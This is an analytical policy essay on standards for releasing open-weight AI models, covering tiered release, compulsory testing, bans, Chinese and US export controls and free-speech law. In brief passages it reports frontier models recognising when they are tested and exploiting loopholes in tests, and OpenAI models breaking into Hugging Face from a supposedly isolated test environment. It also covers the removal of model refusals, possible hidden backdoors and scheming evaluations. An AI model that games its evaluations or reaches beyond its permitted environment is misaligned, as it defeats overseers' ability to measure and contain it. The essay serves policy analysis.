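Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* shows how an open developer might make such a decision. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Two of the four were FAR.AI, which checked whether the models gave help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which checked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and measured what they could do. It concluded that the models were unlikely to add material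 risk beyond that of existing open models, and published them.

By that reasoning, the company behind Heron could publish it too, because people can already download a model that is better at hacking. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. Thinking Machines partly addresses this by also considering whether a release would make an existing dangerous capability easier to use. It expects to change its approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

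Thinking Machines recommends widening access gradually, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports. A model might start with a small group of users on the developer's servers, then go to the public with monitoring, and perhaps reach open weights later. Before releasing the weights, the developer can let customers fine-tune the model without giving them a copy. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage, but the safety argument for it is sound because the developer can still monitor customers and cut them off.

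Thinking Machines doesn't present this as a complete standard. It hasn't settled what evidence should allow a model to advance to the next stage or keep it from advancing, and it plans to publish more detailed criteria. For now, another company could follow the same steps with Heron and reach a different decision.

### Proportional evaluation

Tiered release depends on good tests, which most developers of open models don't seem to run. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026) that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, miss risks distinctive to open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches and review 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

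Casper and colleagues found a similar gap in the technical reports on frontier open models, most of which don't include tests of altered versions. They knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release. (Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so the findings aren't fully independent.)

If a government made all four approaches compulsory, almost every open developer would have to change what it does, but this wouldn't amount to a ban. Running a missing test is much easier than inventing a safeguard that nobody can remove. The review covered how developers test their models, and doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous.

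Tse and colleagues propose scaling the testing of an open model to how capable it is compared with the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit. One that equals them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the model's design or the tools it can use.

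The drawback is that a model can move into a lighter category without becoming any safer. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that no public model could complete the centre's simulated attack on a company. If the simulations were comparable, Heron would have been ahead of the frontier then. By December it would be well behind and would need less testing, even though the rural clinic might still be running the same software as in March.

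Proportional evaluation would specify how the company should test Heron. To turn it into a release rule, a government would still have to choose who checks the results and what happens to a model that does badly.

### Compulsory testing

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei called for the law to require testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He welcomed industry proposals to entirely exempt less capable models, such as those built by start-ups and universities. He wrote that whether open models are riskier should be determined by testing "rather than be decided in advance". He did not say who would judge the results or what would happen to a model that failed.

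In November, Amodei was more specific. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for frontier laboratories that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. For an open model, blocking training could be more useful than a recall, because it happens before there are any weights to copy. But officials would have to predict how dangerous a model will be before anyone can test it.

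Testing open and closed models in the same way makes it complicated for a regulator to set the limit, though it sounds fair and MacCarthy also wants equally rigorous tests for both. If the limit is two successes in ten with all safeguards removed, Heron fails narrowly and the leading closed models, with six or seven, fail badly. Few governments would want to take those models off the market. A regulator could give closed developers credit for monitoring users and blocking attackers, and the leading models might then pass. Heron's company can't promise to do either, so Heron gets no credit and still fails.

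The same test would therefore lead to a lower limit for open models, which Tse and colleagues propose directly. This isn't necessarily unfair, since a closed developer can stop some attacks. But attackers sometimes get past the safeguards on a company's servers, and if a regulator gives those safeguards too much credit, the rule will favour closed models by more than the difference in risk justifies.

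### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, would give closed developers a reason to release open models. The leading American laboratories want Congress to grant them a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, particularly theft and distillation of their models, without being liable. The brief proposes that laboratories claiming this protection should commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

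Gupta and his co-authors think developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish open models only occasionally, so nobody can plan around the next release. They also cite price, since any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, and competition among these hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing.

A schedule would help countries that worry about American companies abandoning open models. It would also put pressure on the evaluators, because customers would be waiting for each release. A laboratory that preferred to keep its models closed would have little reason to make them pass if it kept its antitrust protection when they failed. If it lost the protection, it might publish a weak model just to meet the schedule, although the brief calls for capable ones.

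This wouldn't create a baseline for everyone, because the duties apply only to laboratories that claim the protection. Heron's company is small and may have no need to cooperate with its competitors. If so, it could publish Heron as it can now, and Moonshot could do the same with its next model.

### Duties that depend on the user

In July 2026, the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, set out principles that tie safeguards to a model's capability, its users and how they deploy it. Under these principles, a hospital that used Heron to arrange appointments might have few duties, while a company that let it act freely on other people's networks would have many.

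Woodward and Rogoyski provide some support for this. They attribute much of the near-term cyber risk to how people deploy and contain models, and think regulators pay too little attention to this. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and put them in a test environment that it wrongly believed was isolated. A rule about publishing weights wouldn't have prevented the break-in. Moonshot warns in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits.

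But a company that publishes weights can't control who uses the model or how they deploy it. The company could assume the worst plausible user, which would make the principles nearly as strict as a test of raw capability. Or the law could place the duties on the people who run the model. Hospitals and banks would mostly comply but criminals wouldn't, so rules about deployment are likely to work better against accidents than against deliberate attacks.

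Under the more lenient reading, Heron's weights would go online and some of its users would have extra duties. This is close to what start-ups want, but it would do little about the network attacks that put Heron over the limit.

### "A DMV for AI"

Some open developers and their investors see any approval before release as a barrier that only large companies can get past. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning the use of rules supposedly made for the public's benefit to keep out competitors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks compared a new AI regulator to the DMV, the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Sacks predicted that models would wait a long time for approval while China, which he doesn't expect to adopt similar rules, moved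 ahead.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a related case in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, which asks policymakers to protect open-source tools from "undue restraints". The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are published, but argues that transparency has repeatedly proved more secure than secrecy.

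Motive alone can't settle the argument, because both sides have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed laboratories stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. But the signatories of Microsoft's letter include Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, and companies that sell chips and hosting for open models. OpenAI signed it too, although Axios had just described the company as Anthropic's ally against open models.

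The cost of compliance is a better reason to worry. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million for each model, the bill for one model would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at about $65 billion in August 2026, according to Kahn. It would be half the annual revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. The same rules could therefore drive the start-up out of the market but not Anthropic.

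Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, or apply only to cutting-edge models. He adds that AI concentrates economic power anyway, because the most capable models need so much computing power, and that open models only partly solve this, since people still need computing power to run them.

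Heron is a hard case for this reply. An exemption based on revenue would protect the small company but also exempt a model that can attack corporate networks. If the exemption were based on capability instead, Heron would have to be tested, and the company would have to pay for it. Governments could avoid much of this problem by paying for the tests themselves, as Britain and the United States presumably did for Kimi K3.

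The risk of long queues also looks exaggerated, at least for hacking assessments. The two governments published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, but they ran only some of their tests, and a regulator examining dozens of models might be much slower. A deadline would help, especially if developers could release a model when the regulator missed it. But that exception would also let a dangerous model through if the regulator was too short of staff to finish on time.

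Chinese developers also take some safety precautions. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while its partners tested the model, and it has endorsed a framework that sets lower limits for open models than for closed ones. These steps are voluntary, so they don't show that Beijing would require the same of every Chinese company. But they are a reason to doubt that Chinese companies would publish everything as soon as American ones had to slow down.

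Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, thinks Sacks offers a false choice between regulation and competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, all subject to food safety rules, even though large chains can probably comply more easily. The comparison is reasonable for competition, but the inspector of an open model has to get it right before release and can't return later to shut it down, as a restaurant inspector can. Careful testing is therefore more important, and mistakes in either direction are more serious.

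Sacks sums up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Testing how well a model hacks can't settle how much danger a country should accept to prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, so people who agree about Heron's test results may still disagree about that.

### A ban above a fixed level

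Other critics of the middle ground would forbid developers to publish the weights of models above some level of capability. The case for this is that attackers can usually remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the weights, so a developer's promises about safe use offer little protection. A fixed level would also be harder to reinterpret than a judgement about society's resilience, and developers would know which models they could release.

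However, the ban would make no allowance for models already in circulation. Heron's company would have to keep the weights private and sell access through its own servers, even though anyone could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ban would keep another capable hacking tool off the internet, but it would make little difference to criminals. It would do more good when applied to a model that was better at hacking than any already published.

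*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. In the United States, a law requiring permission to publish might face a free-speech challenge.

The best-known bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It would therefore mainly restrict what a company may build, and keeping the weights private wouldn't make a forbidden system legal. Heron would be affected if it had one of the listed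 traits or counted as advanced development, which is quite possible if Reason is right that the bill would cover today's AI.

A ban on publishing the most capable models is closer to tiered release than either side's language suggests. Özcan and colleagues accept that models may eventually become too capable to release openly in any safe form, and that keeping them from most of the world may then be safest. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line. The main difference is that a tiered system allows decisions to be revised. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. A tiered system could then let its developer publish it, while a fixed ban would keep it private until legislators changed the law.

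### Measurable limits and judgement

The proposals disagree about Heron partly because some rely on what it can do and others on what it adds:

| Proposal | How specific is the pass mark? | What probably happens to Heron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiered release, Özcan and colleagues | No number; safety institutes would develop thresholds | Verified researchers get copies, and others use a sandbox |
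| Coloured zones, Tse and colleagues | Red lines for each danger, with an overall judgement for open models | Staged release after a yellow line, suspension after a red one |
| Staged release, Thinking Machines | Mainly a comparison with existing open models | The company publishes it |
| Proportional evaluation, Paskov and colleagues | Four approaches that reviewers can check | The company tests it thoroughly, and somebody else sets the limit |
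| Compulsory testing, Anthropic | No number in the July proposal | It depends on the limit and the credit given for safeguards |
| Antitrust bargain, Manhattan Institute | Independent evaluations | The company can publish it without joining the bargain |
| Little Tech Association's principles | Capability, users and deployment all count | The company publishes it, and some users have extra duties |
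| Ban above a fixed level | A number or a defined ability | The company keeps the weights private |

Proportional evaluation is the closest to a checklist that an outsider could apply today, since Paskov and colleagues have already applied it to 37 model families. But a developer could meet this standard with a model that its own tests show is dangerous. Only a ban would need to define precisely how dangerous a model can be, because a court would have to decide whether a company had broken the ban.

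A precise limit can also be less objective than it looks. Suppose Heron's true success rate is exactly two in ten, so that it just meets the limit. In a test of ten attempts, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least three times and so exceeding the limit by luck. With 100 attempts, its chance of succeeding 30 or more times would be only about 1%. At AISI's highest estimate of about $85 an attempt, 100 attempts would cost about $8,500. A regulator could easily afford that and shouldn't ban a model on the basis of only ten attempts.

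More attempts don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer that knows in advance the exact network used in a test could also train its model to do badly on it. Regulators would need to keep some tests secret and change them regularly, but this would make it harder for an honest developer to predict the result.

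A standard might work best if a published score determined which models need an outside review, and the reviewers then considered how much each model adds to what people can already download. Heron would get a review because of its three successes, and might pass because Kimi K3.1 Pro is already available. To stop the baseline from shifting indefinitely, the law could set a higher score above which reviewers could not take other models into account. Developers would need to know both scores before they start training, because filtering the training data, the most lasting safeguard yet found, has to be done beforehand.

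## Can a government stop open models from crossing its borders?

A release standard binds only the developers a government can enforce it against. Residents of a country that adopts one may still download models that failed a similar test abroad or were never tested. The country may also want to keep its own best models from rivals. The government can try to control what its developers send abroad, forbid its residents to use foreign models, or deny foreign developers the chips, rented computing power and model outputs they train with.

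None of these measures retrieves weights that are already public. They differ in how they affect future releases and countries that rely on models developed elsewhere.

| Restriction | Copies already public | Future open releases | Other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls on a country's own models | No effect | The government can delay or refuse them | They may lose the next version |
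| A ban on using foreign models | Still online, but lawful firms stop using them | The same, and developers lose some reason to publish | They can carry on unless the banning country presses them |
| Limits on chips, rented computing and distillation | No effect | They come later or are less capable | They have fewer new models to choose from |

### China's draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of export-controlled technologies. The commerce ministry explained in July 2025 that nobody may export a prohibited technology, exporters need a licence for a restricted one, and they can export anything else freely once they register the contract. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that hostile groups could use some of these, such as AI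 that writes and mutates malicious code, to attack critical infrastructure and government systems.

Several entries come in a stricter and a milder version:

| Subject | Export prohibited | Export restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Large models trained on China's "core data" | Large models trained on "important data" |
| Agents | Agents made for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Agents above a certain level of performance |
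| Hacking | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software flaws |

The draft would also restrict some large models whatever their training data. According to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, it would cover models with more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the ten best in the world. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters.

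These limits are a poor guide to danger. GLM-5 was far below both numerical limits, yet its successor GLM-5.2 led open models at hacking until Kimi K3 appeared. The ranking might cover such a model, but only while it is near the top. Once enough competitors overtake it, it can leave China freely, even though it is as capable as before. That makes sense if the aim is to protect a commercial lead, and the ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. A safety threshold should instead stay where it is until defences improve.

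For open models, the exceptions to the controls matter more than the list. The controls don't cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. They also don't cover access to a restricted model through a website, an app or another company's software, or lightweight versions that run on a user's device. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company that installs it on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

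New open-source releases of AI technology would also qualify for automatic licences, which in trade law usually means that officials approve every complete application. The ministry says exporters could export almost as soon as they report. This presumably helps only with restricted technologies, since nobody may export prohibited ones. A company that trained a model on core national data could not publish it at all.

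The hacking entries are harder to interpret. If officials counted a general-purpose model that can write malware as "malicious code generation" technology, they could prohibit the open release of almost any leading model. If they applied the entry only to tools built to write malware, it would hardly affect open models. The ministry has said that most AI technologies will remain freely exportable, which suggests the narrower reading.

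### Registration, and what Beijing gains from it

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Until a final catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology has to register first. This applies to sales, licences for foreign users and cases where a technology's owner comes under foreign control, including deals already under way. The exporter states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. These requirements suit sales better than open releases, because a developer that posts weights online can't say who will download them.

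Registration did not stop releases in the first weeks. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models and licensed technology abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the comment period. The draft did not immediately halt publication, but these releases are weak evidence of how officials would apply the prohibitions, which were not yet in force.

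CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, written by Vivek Chilukuri that October, says the draft could mark a shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. The discussions in July had pointed the same way. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes proposals for simple licences for weaker models and much closer monitoring of stronger ones. By mid-July, Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute had concluded in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026) that China appeared to be choosing to guard its technology, while America still had the chance to spread its own.

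The October draft is milder than that. Two Beijing lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the AI entries and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Yuyuan Tantian speaks for the state, so it has reason to make the process sound friendly, but the draft's exceptions for open source support the lawyers' description.

Still, the draft would give Beijing a routine procedure, which it has lacked, for every large open release. If officials later wanted to block a release, they could stop granting the licence automatically. Some Chinese scholars already want some releases blocked. The Jamestown Foundation describes a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University that would require developers only to file a notice for basic open-source technology, impose security assessments and export controls on frontier technology, and in principle keep the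 technology most important to national security unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar publication of any model that could help synthesise the components of a biological or chemical weapon.

Beijing's reasons for leniency could also weaken. An engineer at Z.ai told Jamestown that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because few people have the computers to run them at a threatening scale and the United States already has better models. Cheaper computing or a Chinese lead in AI would undermine that argument.

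A country that has built on Qwen or Kimi can therefore keep using the copies it holds, but the catalogue could still restrict its access to the next version. Membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization may also matter. Twenty-nine countries joined as founding members in Shanghai in July, and the ministry promises members easier access to technology for joint projects. A government that wanted to keep that advantage might hesitate to displease Beijing, even though the models are free.

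### The American rule that left published weights alone

Almost two years earlier, in January 2025, the United States had tried to control model weights through the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework created a worldwide licence requirement, with some exceptions, for the weights of advanced closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The requirement did not apply to published weights.

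*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an odd result of the exemption for published weights. A company that kept its weights on a guarded server might have needed a licence to send them to a customer abroad, while a company that posted equally capable weights on Hugging Face would have needed none. Publishing was the most complete way to export a model, and the only way that never required a licence. The exemption existed because American export law generally doesn't cover published information, and because an export licence normally names a recipient, which makes little sense for a file that anyone can download.

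China's draft exempts what is already public, as the American rule did, but a developer would need a licence before publishing a restricted model. The licence may be automatic, but the government would hear about the release in time to act.

The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Chris McGuire, an expert on export controls, described the situation slightly differently on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said the administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models but had introduced new ones with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The government might send a similar order to a company that was about to publish model weights, but nobody knows whether the courts would uphold it.

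Even a sound legal tool might not achieve much. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, points out that the danger of releasing an American open model depends on whom the government wants to keep it from. China may already have powerful closed models, so it would lose little without access to it. Smaller states and criminal groups rely more on open models and would lose more, unless they could download something as good from another country. At the end of 2026 they could. An American export control on open weights would have held back Amazon's Ergo, the second-best model available, but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was well ahead of it.

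Other countries have also reacted to American controls by looking for alternatives to American models. After the June order, the former US official Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would, at least on the margin, come to prefer Chinese open models to American frontier ones, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. This shows that suppliers in allied countries now regard American export controls as a selling point for their own products, though not that customers have switched.

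### Banning Chinese models at home

In July 2026, days after Kimi K3 launched, Axios reported that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. According to Jamestown, the discussion in Washington also covered labels showing a model's country of origin.

Supporters of restrictions worry about security, political influence and dependence on China. Just Security's article mentions hidden backdoors that could expose a business or government agency to remote access or spying. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Communist Party's control of information is built into Chinese models, so every country that adopts them also imports narratives Beijing prefers. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares free models to the telecoms equipment Huawei sold around the world, arguing that China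 gives away the weights, sells the products around them and leaves users dependent on it.

Amodei argues in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that a ban would not address his main fear, which is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Such a government could do this with models it never published, whether or not American businesses had been using its older ones. A ban also would not stop criminals, who can download the weights from a foreign website and run them in private.

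This objection is decisive against a ban meant to prevent attacks, because attackers would not obey it. The ban could also weaken defence by taking away models like the one Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

But the same objection does not apply to a ban meant to protect users from the models themselves. If Kimi K3 contained a backdoor, the victims would be the hospitals and banks that had installed it, and those organisations would obey a ban. The case for such a ban therefore depends on how likely these flaws are and whether testing can find them. No backdoor has been found in the leading Chinese open models, but a well-made one would be hard to detect. A reasonable response is to keep untested models, Chinese or otherwise, out of power stations and defence networks, and to let low-risk businesses such as bakeries use any model they like.

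A general ban would also be difficult to define. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Thomson Reuters' model, Thomson, is a heavily retrained Qwen3.5. Lawmakers would have to decide whether Thomson, or an American model trained on Qwen's answers, counts as Chinese. If derivatives were exempt, a company could escape the ban with a cheap round of fine-tuning that left a backdoor in place. If all derivatives were covered, American companies would have to abandon products they had spent millions of dollars developing.

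They would also pay more. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that fear of open models is ceding ground to China, and says GLM-5.2 scores within one percentage point of the leading American models at roughly a fifth of the cost. Models one point apart on a benchmark can differ more on difficult work, as the British hacking tests showed, but many businesses don't need a model for difficult work.

A ban could discourage some future releases. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, says a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market because American customers won't accept its online service. If the United States closed that market to open weights too, Z.ai would have one less reason to publish them. It would still want customers in Europe, Asia and Africa, who wouldn't have to follow the American ban. A ban would probably make Chinese open models a little less common worldwide and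 much less common in American companies.

### Are model weights speech?

An American law that required a licence to publish weights, or banned downloading foreign ones, would raise a free speech question under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but advises the government to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway.

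The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, holding that source code was protected expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In 2000 another federal appeals court agreed, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

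Researchers publish weights to share results and study the weights others publish, as they do with source code. But people write source code and can read it, whereas an algorithm produces weights, and nobody can learn much by looking at the numbers. The Bernstein ruling depended heavily on programmers being able to read source code, so a court could decide that weights are closer to a machine than to an essay. On the other hand, nobody can read a music file by looking at its numbers either, and music is protected as speech.

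Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate their function. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. The same reasoning could support a rule against publishing models that can attack corporate networks, but not a rule against models that repeat Chinese propaganda, because that rule would target the content of their output.

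A licence requirement is riskier for the government than a penalty after publication, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission to publish. They do allow some such rules, but in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required three protections. The censor has to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, it has to go to court and prove its case rather than wait to be sued. The court then has to rule promptly. The Supreme Court has also struck down licensing schemes that gave officials no clear criteria.

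If a licence for weights followed these cases, it would have a published limit on dangerous abilities, a deadline for testing and a quick hearing before a judge. The developer would keep the weights private until the hearing was over. A deadline of a few weeks seems realistic, given how quickly the British and American governments tested Kimi K3. The hearing would be harder to arrange, because a judge would have to weigh evidence about hacking or biological weapons that the government might not want to reveal even to the developer.

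If a court later decided that weights were not speech, the government would have lost little by taking Vagle's advice. Small developers also want clear criteria and deadlines from a regulator, whatever the constitution requires. The secret letter that stopped Anthropic's models in June contained no clear criteria or deadlines.

A ban on foreign models would face a related difficulty, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. That precedent seems to weigh against a ban based on Wang's concern about Beijing's narratives. The government would prefer to cite the Court's January 2025 TikTok decision, which upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American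 market. But the Court relied on the danger that TikTok would collect Americans' data for China, and a model running on an American company's servers sends no data to its developer. Evidence of a backdoor would give the government a much stronger case.

### Chips, rented computers and distillation

Controls on hardware avoid most of these problems. A chip is a physical object that somebody has to make and ship, and selling one is not speech. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. If a control can't work on the published file, it has to work on something the developer needs to produce that file.

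The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions have clearly had an effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. He also said it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip.

Yet the best Chinese open models are only a few months behind the best American closed ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to synthetic data and better use of memory, which let it do more with weaker hardware. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen the Chinese system they are meant to weaken, because scarcity drives its companies to acquire capabilities in other ways. Scarcity may motivate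 these companies, but they still need chips to train their models, which would very likely be better today if they had had twenty times as many.

The chip shortage may also have made Chinese models more open, since a company that lacks the chips to serve every customer loses less by publishing its models. Outside developers then improve the models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. Chip controls have therefore probably made Chinese models weaker and their developers more willing to release them openly.

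For years the controls also had a large gap, because a Chinese laboratory that could not import Nvidia's chips could rent them in a data centre abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre's owner usually needs American chips more than it needs any one Chinese customer, so it has good reason to comply. But it may not know who the customer is if a laboratory rents through an intermediary.

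The Business Times reported the same month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The figure comes from unnamed sources, and a company hoping to change the policy might exaggerate. If it is accurate, Moonshot's latest model would be on average six months old with a release every twelve months, compared with three months old with a release every six. Even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, the average lag would grow by about three months. That would substantially help people fixing software, since the lag in hacking was only four to seven months, but the rule would still only delay the models.

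Distillation is harder to control, because a laboratory needs only enough accounts to send a better model many questions. The closed developer can check its customers' identities, look for suspicious patterns and block them, but a customer collecting training data can look much like a company that uses the model heavily. Governments can add penalties, though American courts have little power over a laboratory in Beijing. FDD reports that the Chinese commerce ministry's talks in July also covered tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. Such penalties would be even harder to enforce for open models, because anyone can download a copy and query it without the developer knowing.

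Unlike a release standard, all these measures restrict harmless models as well as dangerous ones. If Moonshot can't rent a chip, it can't use that chip to train a model that translates medical leaflets into Swahili either. If Chinese releases slowed, a country that relies on open weights would have older models to fall back on, and it would depend more on closed American models unless American companies published more open ones. Chip controls also don't stop an American company from releasing a dangerous open model, because it can still buy all the chips it can afford.

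Export controls on chips don't make a laboratory safer. A company with fewer chips still decides how to test its model, and it may be tempted to use less of its scarce computing power for testing. The American government could use the same leverage to encourage testing, by licensing rented computing power to foreign laboratories that agree to independent tests before publishing weights. The United Arab Emirates' deal for American chips shows that such bargains are possible, but one with Chinese laboratories would be much harder. The Chinese government might forbid them to let foreigners inspect unpublished models, and many in Washington would object to helping a rival train better models, however well tested they were.

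## Who can be held to a standard once a model has been copied?

Chip controls can slow a foreign laboratory, but they don't affect what happens to a model after its release. By then other people and companies are handling the weights, and a regulator may find some of them much easier to reach than the developer.

Suppose a laboratory with no office in the EU trains a model called Curlew outside the EU. Like DeepSeek-V3, Curlew has 37 billion active parameters and took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. The laboratory releases the weights under an open-source licence, and an American platform hosts them. Someone using a pseudonym removes the model's refusals and uploads the altered version. A hospital in Lisbon chooses this version because it answers doctors' questions about lethal doses, which the original refused. The hospital runs it on machines rented from a cloud company to advise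 doctors on prescriptions, and some of the advice is dangerously wrong. An extortion gang downloads the same version to help it break into company networks.

| Party | What a regulator could demand | What it could detect | What penalty would bite | How easily the activity could move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Tests before release, if the law covers the model | The published weights, but not how the developer tested them | Loss of European customers, if it has any | It is already abroad |
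| Platform | Checks on uploaders, labels and removal of files | Public uploads and download counts | Fines and loss of European business | Users can post the files elsewhere within hours |
| Stranger | Paperwork, and only after a very large alteration | The altered file, but rarely the person | Loss of an account, or prosecution if found | Almost instantly |
| Cloud company | Customer checks, records and suspension of accounts | Who rents which chips, and for how long | Fines and loss of public contracts | Small models can run on a personal computer, while large ones need another supplier |
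| Hospital | Tests, records and human supervision | Nearly everything, through inspections | Fines, lawsuits and an order to stop | It can't move |

### The developer

Curlew is open source and below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the EU requires its developer to have only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and no representative there. If the AI Office asked how the developer had tested Curlew, nobody in Europe would have a duty to answer.

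A stricter law would help only if the developer had something to lose, such as European customers. CEPS says the investigations of DeepSeek in 13 jurisdictions after its January 2025 launch showed how hard it is to enforce rules against a developer abroad.

The developer can also opt out by clearly excluding the EU when it releases the model. The European Commission then treats whoever builds the model into a system for use in the EU as the provider instead. The Lisbon hospital would then have to supply a summary of training data it had never seen. A licence that excludes the EU isn't open source, so the hospital would probably need the full technical documentation too. This rule might deter careful hospitals from using Curlew, but the laboratory would lose nothing unless it wanted European users.

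A developer could try to control later users through its licence. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, lists possible terms such as audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and compensation for fines that a modifier causes. It warns that such terms could cause problems for open-source models. The developer also couldn't enforce them against a user whose identity it doesn't know.

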